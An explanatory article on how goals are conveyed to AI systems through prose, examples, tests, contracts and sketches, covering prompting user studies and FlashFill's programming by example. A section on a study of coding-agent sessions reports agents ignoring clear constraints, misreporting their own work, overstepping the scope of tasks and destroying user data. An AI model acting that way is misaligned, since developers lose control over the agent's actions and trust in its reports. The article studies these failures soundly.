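# Conveying goals to AI through examples, tests and structured specifications

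## What are the alternatives to telling an AI in prose what you want?

Large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text, answer requests with text or code. People mostly write these requests in ordinary prose, but there are other ways to specify a goal. Programmers have long used tests, type declarations and logical conditions to define what a program should do, and researchers have built systems that infer a program from a few sample inputs and outputs. In more recent methods, the request is a structured document, or code that describes what a call to the model should take in and return.

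Prose can fail to convey what a user wants even on very small tasks. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", applied to the list [1,2,3,2,4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. Lahiri reports that language models typically write code for the first reading, and that the code runs without error. Whether it is wrong depends on what the user meant. The example comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, explain that the programmer there wanted [1,3,4].

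### Describing an outcome

Conventional software makes the user choose operations, such as deleting a word or drawing a line between two points. A user of a current AI system describes the outcome and leaves the operations to the machine. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment* that the database language SQL and the web-page language HTML already worked this way, and that language models have made the approach far more capable.

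They divide the problem of getting such a system to do what one wants into three objectives, illustrated by a person who asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app". *Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. The assistant might reply that it will write a JavaScript and HTML app for adding and deleting items, so a user who wanted a phone app can object. *Process alignment* is agreement on how to produce it, such as which libraries and coding style to use. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user verify and understand the result, for instance by running the code in a sealed-off environment and adding comments to it.

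A system can do well on one kind of alignment and badly on another. An image generator may produce flawlessly photorealistic images but leave out something the user asked for, which Terry and colleagues count as low specification alignment. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) notes that a model fails at evaluation alignment if it leaves users unable to verify its answers, even when those answers are correct.

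The alternatives to prose are mainly tools for specification alignment, though some also help with checking. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the output, and observe that the two sometimes coincide. For example, "solve x³ − x = 0" describes the task and also provides a way to check an answer, by substituting it into the equation, whereas "write a friendly email" provides no such check.

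### Intent, specification and what lies between them

*Intent* means what the user wants, including what the user has not said or has not yet decided. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, defines it more formally as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system is to bring about. A *specification* is any artefact that states what a result must be like, whether a sentence, a test or a forty-page document.

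A goal is *underdetermined* when several different behaviours fit everything the user has supplied. Goals are usually underdetermined in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) write that most specifications, especially those from non-programmers, leave the problem "radically ill-posed", because many programs satisfy them.

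Leaving details unspecified need not do any harm. If the user does not care about the order of the numbers, [1,3,4] and [4,3,1] are equally good answers, and specifying an order would be wasted effort. A specification is *underspecified* only when it omits a requirement the user does care about. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer writing a prompt for a trip-advising chatbot. The prompt covers the task and the tone and forbids handling bookings, but omits visa requirements. A chatbot that never mentions visas has followed its instructions, but the traveller may be turned back at the border.

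### The range of forms

*From API to NLI* (2020) calls prose the most flexible kind of specification and the one that takes the least effort to write, despite its ambiguity. This is an advantage for loose requests, because someone who types "make a bar chart of sales data" would accept many different charts. *Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely with natural ones, predicts that the advantage shrinks and then reverses as the task becomes more specific, because spelling things out in words starts to take more effort than leaving things unsaid saves.

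A *structured document* is prose with a fixed layout. In the EARS format, for example, each requirement names an event, a condition and the response the system must give. In *spec-driven development*, a developer starts with such a document and gives it to a *coding agent*, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and keeps revising the code. The document takes longer to write than a one-line request, and the writer has to think about cases a short request would skip.

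An *input-output example* pairs one concrete input with the output the user wants. *Programming by example* produces a program from such pairs alone. A *demonstration* is a worked example that the user places in a language model's prompt for the model to imitate. Anyone who can recognise a right answer can easily write examples. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) suggests that programmers may find examples more intuitive than logical descriptions because they resemble the tests programmers already write.

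A *type* declares what kind of value a program takes and returns, and software can check that the code matches this declaration without running it. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A *sketch* is a partial program in which the user writes the overall structure and leaves gaps, or "holes", for the intricate details. A machine then fills the holes so that the program meets a stated condition.

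A *contract* is a checkable condition on a program's inputs (a *precondition*) or outputs (a *postcondition*). Simple contracts are extra lines in an ordinary programming language. More ambitious ones use a language such as Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove that the program meets the condition on every possible input. Writing these takes specialist skill. Domain-specific languages, which are notations built for one narrow kind of task, are at the far end of Lahiri's range. A specification in one of these languages is complete enough for software to generate the program from it.

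The remove-duplicates request, for a user who wants [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4], looks like this in several of these forms:

| Form | The request in that form | A wrong program that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Given a list of integers, remove duplicates" | One that keeps a copy of every number |
| Structured document | "When a number occurs more than once in the input, the function shall leave that number out of the result" | One that also discards the number 7 |
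| Type | A list of integers goes in, a list of integers comes out | One that reverses the list |
| Input-output example | [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4] | One that deletes every 2 |
| Tests | The same pair, plus [5,5,6] gives [6] and [ ] gives [ ] | One that returns nothing for lists of more than five numbers |
| Sketch | Keep each number whose count in the input equals __, so that the example above holds | None, if the gap takes a whole number: only 1 works |
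| Contract | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result | One that returns [1,1,3,4] |

The order is rough because how much a form specifies depends on what was unclear to begin with. A type takes almost no effort to write and constrains the program on every input, but it cannot distinguish between the two readings of the request. One example can, though it constrains the program on only that input. The sketch does best in the table because its author has already written most of the program.

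*Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) argues that examples remain critical in practice when the full logic is hard to write or understand. It acknowledges that logic can in principle do everything examples do, because a strong enough set of logical constraints implies every correct example.

*Declarative prompt programs*, which do not fit neatly on this scale, are code that states a model call's inputs, outputs and success measure, and leaves the wording of the prompt to software. DSPy is one framework for writing them. They suit tasks such as sorting customer complaints, where the language model does the work each time and there is no finished program to inspect.

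In practice, people nearly always combine these forms with prose. *Skeleton Coding* (2026), for example, compares giving a coding agent tests, function signatures, contracts or EARS requirements, but in every condition the agent also receives the task in plain language.

### What a machine can check

Software can mechanically check a program against examples, types, tests and contracts, but a person or an AI has to interpret prose and structured documents first. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains that a natural-language description has no formal meaning to test a program against, so somebody has to supply a formal specification to connect the two. Lahiri similarly calls the documents that developers write for GitHub's Spec Kit, a spec-driven development tool, "informal and uncheckable".

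The specification system in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* lets developers declare examples that a machine runs as tests, or that an AI agent reads as context while it writes code. An agent that only reads an example may still produce code that contradicts it, but running the example as a test exposes the contradiction.

Checks also differ in which inputs they cover. A test covers the inputs somebody thought to list. An assertion inside the running program covers whatever inputs turn up in use, and catches a violation only when one occurs. A proof covers all inputs. But all three check only whether the program matches the specification, not whether the specification matches what the user wanted. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), who built machine-checked proofs for 500 real software repairs in *SWE-Proof*, say that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches informal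 intent. Lahiri likewise says that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

### Sound and complete specifications

Two terms describe how a specification can miss. A *sound* specification accepts every correct result. A *complete* specification rejects every incorrect one.

Suppose the user who wants to remove duplicated numbers writes the plausible condition "the result is shorter than the input". The input [1,3,4] has no duplicates, so the correct result is also [1,3,4], which the condition rejects. The specification is unsound because it is too strong.

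Now suppose the user writes only "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input". Endres and colleagues show GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, producing this postcondition for the [1,3,4] reading. It excludes the unwanted [1,2,3,4], but it also accepts the empty list for any input, so the specification is incomplete, meaning too weak. Lahiri's version adds the second half of the contract in the table above. It no longer accepts the empty list for every input, but it still accepts [1,1,3,4], where the 1 is repeated. Endres and colleagues note the extreme case, the condition "true", which is sound but useless because it holds for any program.

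Some papers swap the meanings of *soundness* and *completeness*. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound when every behaviour it admits is intended, which Lahiri calls completeness. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) does the same. One of its cases asks for the first position of an element in a sorted list, and it labels a specification that accepts a later position "unsound", where Lahiri would say incomplete. *SpecRL* (2026) doesn't swap the terms, but it measures a specification against the program instead of the intent, so a faithful description of a buggy program would score full marks for both soundness and completeness.

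### Three reasons a goal stays open

The most familiar reason is that the user knows the answer but has not said it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that such omissions are not random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to the defence ministry but does not say whether the action sought is preparation or execution, since the difference is plain to the speaker. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, and nothing in the exchange reveals that another was possible. Using a form other than prose can help even when the user does not realize that anything is missing. Someone who writes that [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4]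 has established that "remove duplicates" means removing every value that appears more than once, perhaps without ever noticing that it could also mean keeping one copy of each.

Sometimes users know what they want but can't express it in the format they are given. A type, for example, cannot specify which numbers to keep. Input-output pairs describe a program's results, so they are a poor way to object to how it produces them. In the user study for *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), several participants wanted to rule out a particular operation in the generated program, could not do so with examples alone, and "expressed extreme frustration". More examples might not have helped, because the participants needed a way to reject the operation itself.

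The remaining case is the user who has not decided what they want. Someone tidying a mailing list may never have considered whether "Anna Berg" and "anna berg" are duplicates, and will form a view only on seeing the two entries merged. Ram and colleagues call this kind of gap *indeterminate* and distinguish it from indifference, because the undecided user would accept some outcomes and reject others but has not yet formed the condition that separates them. No specification, however precise, can record that condition in advance. The user has to see some alternatives first, and Ram and colleagues argue that if the system had proposed different candidates, the user would have formed a different intent.

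## Why do people struggle to state goals in prompts?

A person writing a prompt has to predict what the model can do, which details it needs and what it will produce. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), by Subramonyam and colleagues, uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between someone's initial intention and a prompt that gets good output. This gulf has at least three parts: a capability gap (choosing a goal the model can accomplish), an instruction gap (knowing how best to express that goal) and an intentionality gap (knowing what output to expect).

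The term "gulf of envisioning" builds on two gulfs that the design theorist Donald Norman described in 1988. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of getting a device to do what you want, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what it has done. A confusing door handle can have both, but it does the same thing every time, while a model's output varies between attempts and the user cannot see how the words of the prompt led to it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core design challenge.

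Sorting difficulties into these gaps doesn't show which one causes the most failures. Studies of people writing prompts give a better idea.

### Wrong ideas about how the model works

The early user studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. The failure rates they reported are out of date, but their findings about people's habits may still apply.

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, studied people without AI expertise as they tried to design prompts that would get a model to produce recipes. According to a summary by Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, participants avoided testing their prompts systematically and badly misunderstood how the model worked. Someone who tries a prompt once, gets a decent recipe and stops knows only that the prompt worked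 that one time. Yang and colleagues describe a similar habit among developers, who start with a short prompt and add an instruction whenever they notice something wrong. Developers who work this way can go a long time without adding a rule that matters only occasionally, such as never suggesting a dangerous activity.

People also expect AI assistants to work like other software. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked a model-based assistant for help with a software task, and one explained that "it works same as a search engine". Another typed in keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification to get a relevant reply. Only two of the 16 broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. Participants had prompting guidelines but called them "not necessary" because it was faster to keep trying. This is a known pattern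 in software design called the "active user paradox", in which people would rather get on with the job than stop to learn the tool. It suggests that better prompting advice won't help much if people don't read it.

Even a user with a clear goal and a sensible idea of the system may not know how much detail to give. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) use the term *abstraction matching* for choosing a phrasing at the level of detail the system can reliably act on. They gave 24 people an Excel add-in that used OpenAI's early code model Codex to turn typed requests into Python code, and displayed the result without the code. One task was to find how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won. Several participants asked more or less exactly that, and Codex wrote code that counted the games New Orleans had *hosted*. The request was clear English, but the table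 had a "Host City" column containing "New Orleans" and a "Winner" column containing "New Orleans Saints".

Half the participants used a version that translated the code back into short editable steps, such as "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". One of them recalled noticing the mistake as soon as she read that step. Users of this version could then change "Host City" to "Winner" and run the steps again. They were also better at recognising a partial answer. When the model applied only one or two of the three criteria in a house-hunting task, they tended to build on its answer, while people without the steps were more likely to discard it.

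The steps did not make people measurably faster. Everyone in both groups finished all three tasks, taking about 33 minutes on average with the steps and 28 without. Neither that difference nor the difference in the number of requests was statistically significant. With 12 people per group and tasks that everybody could solve, the study had little chance of detecting a difference in success. It provides stronger evidence about how people recover from a failed request. Across both groups, the most common edit was to drop the current approach or reinterpret the problem (122 times), followed by naming the column to use (104 times). So although the experimenters had fixed the goals in advance, participants still had to do a lot of work to decide what to ask for.

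### Missing information or poor wording?

The New Orleans request may have failed because it was poorly worded or because it didn't mention the right column. If wording is the problem, users need better vocabulary, or models that understand ordinary speech. But rephrasing doesn't help when users leave out information, so they need some way to notice what is missing.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 120 students at three American institutions who had each completed one programming course. Each student wrote prompts to try to get working code for 8 problems from a pool of 48 at the level of that course. The researchers presented each problem as a few input-output examples, because students given a written description might copy it into the prompt. (In an earlier study of young learners, 32% of the prompts were word-for-word copies of the experts' descriptions.) The platform tested the generated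 code automatically, so students didn't have to judge whether it was right. They still struggled to write the first prompt and to repair it.

Many of the students blamed their wording when their prompts failed. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in the experiment. In one problem, the program takes a grocery list and a tax rate and returns the total bill. A student explained that the program should multiply each price by its quantity, add the results and apply the tax, but the resulting code failed. The student then added that the answer should have no more than two decimal places, and the new code passed.

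To test the effect of wording, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 of the prompts and replaced technical terms with near-synonyms that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer", or replaced students' terms with more precise ones. They made 65 kinds of substitution, left the rest of each prompt unchanged, and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 write code from both the original and edited prompts. Most substitutions had weak effects. Some imprecise terms made success less likely, but correcting a student's vocabulary rarely turned a bad prompt into a good one.

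To test whether missing information makes prompts fail, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each problem should contain, usually three to six. They then tracked which clues each student added, removed or reworded over 303 sequences of attempts. Prompts with a missing clue almost always failed. Students who got stuck tended to make trivial edits and cycle through the same wrong outputs. One student, working on a problem about groceries, began with most of the clues, made a trivial change, then added detail about the list, which the prompt already described well enough. On the fourth attempt, the student added a missing clue but then gave up, when the prompt still lacked only the rounding.

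The study's evidence about wording is stronger than its evidence about information, because the researchers changed the wording of prompts and measured the effect, but only observed what information the prompts contained. The teachers also based their lists of clues partly on what successful prompts contained, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the lists were made. But the cases where a student adds one fact and the code starts working are hard to explain unless the added information made the difference.

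In the grocery problem, one of the examples on the student's screen gave a bill of 15.44. The exact amount is 15.4401, so the example already contained the fact that the student's description left out. The platform deliberately withheld the examples from the model. With them, the model would have had evidence that long decimals were wrong, although all three examples fit both rounding the number and cutting off the extra digits.

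### What a model fills in without being told

Prompt-writers struggle to know which requirements they can safely leave out. Leaving one out does no harm if the model meets it anyway, and good prompt-writers rely on this constantly. For example, nobody tells a model to spell words correctly.

Yang and colleagues, whose trip-advising chatbot omitted visa requirements, measured how often models meet a requirement that the prompt doesn't mention. The three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they compiled 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and an analysis of model errors, keeping only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. A script or a second model checked each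 output against all 20. In a sample that people also checked by hand, the second model's results matched theirs 95.6% of the time.

A model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if its outputs satisfied it at least 98% of the time. If the requirement was to mention visas, a model that did so nine times out of ten would fall short. The three models tested guessed correctly in 41.1% of cases. On average, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out.

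When prompts left requirements out, models still met 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as a weather warning that applies only to some trips. Developers don't seem to be good at telling which requirements they need to state. Without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts, so developers probably didn't need to write many of them down.

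A model that meets an unstated requirement may also stop meeting it when the model is updated or the rest of the prompt changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, using the same prompts. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt did not ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A developer who found the chatbot fine in May would have no particular reason to test it again in August. When the rest of the prompt changed, accuracy on a requirement varied more than twice as much if the requirement was unstated.

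Stating every requirement doesn't reliably work either. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but accuracy on others dropped sharply for no visible reason. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%. Because adding a requirement can lower accuracy on the others, it makes sense to focus on what the model would otherwise get wrong. Yang and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy with software that searches for the best subset of requirements to state.

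These numbers depend on the list of requirements, and more formatting rules would have raised the 41.1% figure. The prompts were synthetic, and no developers took part. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well handle 19 requirements. The instability seems less likely to disappear, because it comes from default behaviour that changes between versions, and more capable models also have default behaviour.

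### Goals that arrive in pieces

People often begin with a vague request and fill in the details as the conversation goes on, partly because seeing an output changes what they want. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested how this affects a model's performance by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that together contain the same information. In one of the complete instructions, the user asks how long a boy will need to get 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time.

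If the prompt mentions the melting last, a model that answers early will probably output three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour. The model has all the facts by the end and only needs to drop its earlier answer.

The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and querying databases. Average performance was 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when the facts arrived one by one. The paper also reports the average drop as 39%, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size. Performance dropped even in conversations of two turns. To check whether splitting the instruction was itself harmful, the researchers also presented all the pieces together as a bulleted list in one message.

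Most of the decline was in reliability. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts on the same task grew a great deal. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with wrong assumptions, and then rely on their previous answer even when new information contradicted it. Unlike the programming students, the user here leaves nothing out, but the model still misunderstands because of the order in which the facts arrive.

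A small language model played the user in these conversations, which makes them tidier than real ones. It never wandered off the subject, and it revealed every fact if the conversation went on long enough, so Laban and Hayashi think real conversations are probably worse. But nobody warned the assistants that the request was incomplete, which a user could easily do. The models tested go up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the 25-point gap may be quite different for 2026 models.

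### When the instruction was clear

All of these studies either gave users a task or simulated the users. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied developers pursuing their own goals. They collected 20,574 sessions with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, recorded in 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for episodes in which the developer visibly objected to or corrected something the agent had done. The language model GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

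GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with what went wrong and why:

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | A main cause, with its share of those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violated a developer's constraint | 38.33% | Failure to follow a clear instruction (73.68%) |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Underspecified request (44.10%) |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.58% | Impossible to tell from the log (48.17%) |
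| Code was faulty | 17.82% | Impossible to tell from the log (49.50%) |
| Agent misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | Acting before gathering enough facts (41.01%) |
| Agent did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Expanding the scope of the task (66.99%) |

A better specification could prevent the kind of failure in the second row. In one session, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent added infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the reader scrolls down, and called it pagination. The developer, who evidently expected page controls, asked how to get to the next page. A sketch of the page or one line about a "next" button would have made the request clear.

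In the first row, the developer had usually said what they wanted. Agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as finished without the approval the developer had required. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. More precise instructions would probably have helped little, because the agent had received the instructions and didn't follow them.

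Multiplying the figures gives a rough estimate that misreadings caused by an underspecified request make up about 12% of all episodes, and violated constraints caused by a failure to follow instructions make up about 28%. Across all types of breakdown, underspecified instructions are a cause in 15.36% of episodes and failure to follow instructions in 36.49%. On these figures, a better form of specification addresses only the smaller part of the problem.

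A checkable form might still help with some of the rest, since a failing test would show that the finished code violated a constraint. But many of the constraints that agents violated governed how they worked (what Terry and colleagues call process alignment), such as when to ask permission or which to-do list to use, and a test of the code would not catch those violations.

In command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work, violated constraints accounted for 49.49% of episodes, against 32.26% in code editors. Underspecified instructions were a less common cause in command-line tools, at 11.15% against 17.65%. The rate of visible breakdowns per message fell over the period, but violated constraints made up a growing share of them. Neither comparison isolates a single factor, because the two groups used different agents for different work and the agents changed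 over time.

The percentages may be misleading because the study counts only objections that developers typed. It misses developers who fix the code by hand without commenting and those who never notice the problem. It therefore probably undercounts underspecified requests more than broken rules. A developer who has just said "don't ask for confirmation" will notice being asked, but one who forgot about visas may not notice that the chatbot omits them. The logs also come only from people who made their sessions public, which leaves out private projects and most company work.

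About 30% of episodes also have more than one label for what went wrong, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. It can be hard to distinguish breaking a rule from misreading an intention. In the paper's example of a violated constraint, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data, and the agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the user pool again. According to the paper, the agent "should have inferred" the constraint from the developer's reaction to the first loss, so the constraint seems at least partly like an unstated requirement.

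The causes are the least certain part. Two researchers who independently labelled a sample of 100 episodes agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their reconciled labels in 72% of cases. In 26.85% of all episodes, the cause was labelled as impossible to determine from the log. If all of those were underspecified requests, that cause would be more common than failure to follow instructions. This seems unlikely, because the undetermined cases are concentrated among faulty code and false reports of success, where a vague request is not the most natural explanation. The order of the two causes is probably right for the breakdowns that developers complained about, but the ratio between them could be quite wrong.

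## What can a program infer from a few input-output examples?

Examples can contain requirements that a user forgets to state, as the grocery bill of 15.44 did for the programming students. In programming by example, the software has to work out how to handle other inputs from the examples alone.

The best-known system of this kind is FlashFill. For *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied Excel help forums and found that people who needed a formula mostly explained what they wanted with examples. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from rows of messy text. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a row that had no bracket. The expert then suggested looking for the first hyphen, which failed on a row with a hyphenated name. A third suggestion worked on the whole spreadsheet.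 It was to look for three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, another hyphen and four more characters. These exchanges could take days. Gulwani built software to do the expert's job, and Microsoft shipped it as the Flash Fill feature of Excel in Office 2013.

### Six programs that fit one example

Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of full names, and the user types "Lopez" next to "Ana Lopez". Most people would guess that the user wants surnames, but at least six simple programs give that output:

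| Program | "Ana Lopez" | "Maria del Mar Ruiz" | "Ian McEwan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Lopez | Ruiz | McEwan |
| Second word | Lopez | del | McEwan |
| Everything after the first space | Lopez | del Mar Ruiz | McEwan |
| Text from the second capital | Lopez | Mar Ruiz | McEwan |
| Text from the last capital | Lopez | Ruiz | Ewan |
| The constant "Lopez" | Lopez | Lopez | Lopez |

If the user adds that "Maria del Mar Ruiz" should give "Ruiz", only two of the six still fit: the last word, and the text from the last capital letter onward. These give the same result for most names, but for "Ian McEwan" the first gives "McEwan" and the second gives "Ewan".

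The *consistent set*, or version space, contains all the programs in a given language that fit the examples so far. A new example can shrink this set or leave it unchanged. If the user's second example had been "Ian McEwan" with the output "McEwan", four programs would have remained instead of two.

### How FlashFill finds the programs that fit

FlashFill searches only programs in a small language for manipulating text. These programs can copy part of the input, insert fixed text, join pieces together, repeat a step and handle different cases differently. A program finds the start and end of the part to copy by counting characters or by matching the surrounding text, for example "just before the last word". The language has no information about what words mean, so its programs can't turn a date into a day of the week.

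The algorithm first takes each example separately and works out every way to produce the output from the input, apart from some programs with loops. There are far too many to list. The 12 characters of "425-706-7709" can be cut into consecutive pieces in 2,048 ways. Each piece might be fixed text or a copy of something in the input, and there are many ways to describe where to copy from.

However, the way a program produces one piece doesn't affect how it can produce the next. The algorithm therefore builds a graph with a node for each position in the output, including both ends, and an edge for each pair of positions. The phone number needs only 78 edges. Each edge stores every way to produce the text between its two positions, and each path from the first node to the last is a way to build the whole output. The algorithm also stores descriptions of start and end positions separately, so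 ten start descriptions and ten end descriptions represent a hundred ways to copy the same text. Gulwani, Harris and Singh report in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (2012) that a later version, which could also look up values in tables, typically represented about 10²⁰ expressions in a structure averaging 600 symbols.

The next step combines the graphs for different examples and keeps only the programs they share. The graph for "Ana Lopez" includes the constant "Lopez" and the second word. Neither produces "Ruiz" from "Maria del Mar Ruiz", so both drop out.

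Sometimes no single rule fits every example. One Excel task was to put phone numbers into a standard format and add the area code 425 where it was missing, so that "323-708-7700" stayed the same but "235 7654" became "425-235-7654". In such cases the algorithm sorts the examples into groups that can share a rule, then looks for a condition that separates the groups. For the phone numbers, the condition is whether the input contains at least three separate numbers.

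The algorithm tries to use as few groups as possible. Otherwise, it could put every example in its own group and produce the program "if the name has at least three words, output Ruiz; otherwise, output Lopez". This program fits both surname examples but is useless for the rest of the spreadsheet.

### How FlashFill picks one

FlashFill then ranks the remaining programs, generally putting simpler and more general ones first. Programs with fewer pieces rank higher, and copying from the input ranks above fixed text, so the constant "Lopez" ranks below the programs that copy. Programs that find a position from the surrounding text rank above those that count characters. Wide character classes also rank above narrow ones. Letters are a wider class than capital letters, so this should favour the program that copies the last word over the one that copies the text from the last capital.

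Gulwani acknowledges that some of these preferences are subjective. They worked well on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team. The prototype took less than 0.1 seconds on average and never needed more than four rounds of examples, and usually only one if the user began with an example of each format in the data. But Gulwani designed the language around tasks like these, so the results don't show how well the approach works on other kinds of problems.

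A sensible preference among programs that fit the examples can still lead to the wrong one. Pu and colleagues describe a FlashFill-like system that was given the example "Richard Feynman" with the output "Mr Feynman". Because the system's ranking penalised fixed text, it chose a program that took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard". For "Stephen Wolfram", that program produced "Ms Wolfram".

The FlashFill prototype had a partial safeguard against such mistakes. It ran the consistent programs on every row, filled each cell with the top-ranked answer and highlighted cells where the programs disagreed. With the two surviving surname programs, it would highlight "Ian McEwan". But both programs turn "Vincent van Gogh" into "Gogh", so it would not highlight that cell even if the user wanted "van Gogh".

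A difference between programs matters only if it changes the output on the user's data. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn had a list of web addresses with their page hits and wanted to count only the hits for addresses in a "pictures" directory. The prototype filled in the right numbers, but the program it had found checked whether an address contained at least six slashes, which was true of all the pictures pages in Zorn's spreadsheet and no others.

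Gulwani argues that software only needs to narrow the possibilities to programs that agree on the inputs in the spreadsheet. That is reasonable for a one-off job, and Zorn got the numbers he wanted. But his statistics were weekly, and if he had reused the program a week later, it would have missed any new page placed directly in the pictures directory, because that page's address would have only five slashes.

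### How many examples are enough?

In learning theory, the *teaching dimension* of a target program is the smallest number of examples that rules out every other program in the language. The teaching dimension of a whole language is the number needed for its hardest target. If the language contains only the six surname programs, one example is enough. Each program gives a different output for "Maria del Mar McEwan", so the output the user types identifies the program. The user in the earlier example gave two names, and two programs still fit both.

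The number of examples needed depends on the language as well as the target. In a general-purpose language such as Python, no finite number is enough if the possible inputs are unlimited. For any list of examples, someone can write a program that stores the listed answers and outputs "Lopez" for every other input. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that behave differently on other data.

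A spreadsheet user could in principle specify every output by giving an example for each row, but would then not need a program. A useful system has to choose a program before the examples have ruled out the alternatives. It can do this by restricting the language programs can be written in, ranking the programs or using other evidence about what the user wants.

### What the choice of examples reveals

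Pu and colleagues propose that the user's choice of examples can provide this evidence. People explaining a rule tend to pick examples that distinguish it from other rules. A system can therefore search for the program that would have led someone to choose these examples. This is *pragmatic inference*, an idea from the study of how listeners work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

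In a simple example, a row of four cells contains one unbroken block of filled cells, so ten blocks are possible. The user has the block of cells 2 and 3 in mind and reveals that each of these cells is filled. Four blocks still fit: cells 2–3, cells 1–3, cells 2–4 and the whole row. To rule out the other three, the user would also have to reveal that cells 1 and 4 are empty. The block's teaching dimension, the number of examples needed to identify it with certainty, is therefore four, but a person would probably guess it after two.

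The pragmatic system calculates its guess in three stages:

1. A *literal listener* gives every consistent program the same probability. With four blocks left, each gets 1/4.
2. A simulated *speaker* chooses each example in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the intended program.
3. A *pragmatic listener* gives each program a probability in proportion to how likely this speaker would be to choose the user's examples for it.

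A speaker with the whole row in mind would be more likely to reveal that cells 1 and 4 are filled, because only one unbroken block includes both ends. Pointing to cells 2 and 3 is therefore evidence against the whole row. For the block of cells 2–3, the speaker picks cell 2 with probability 0.25 and then cell 3 with probability 0.3, for a combined probability of 0.075. For the whole row, the same calculation gives about 0.046. After scaling the four results to add up to one, the pragmatic listener narrowly favors the intended block, cells 2–3, with a probability of 0.31. It gives 0.28 to cells 1–3, 0.21 to cells 2–4 and 0.19 to the whole row.

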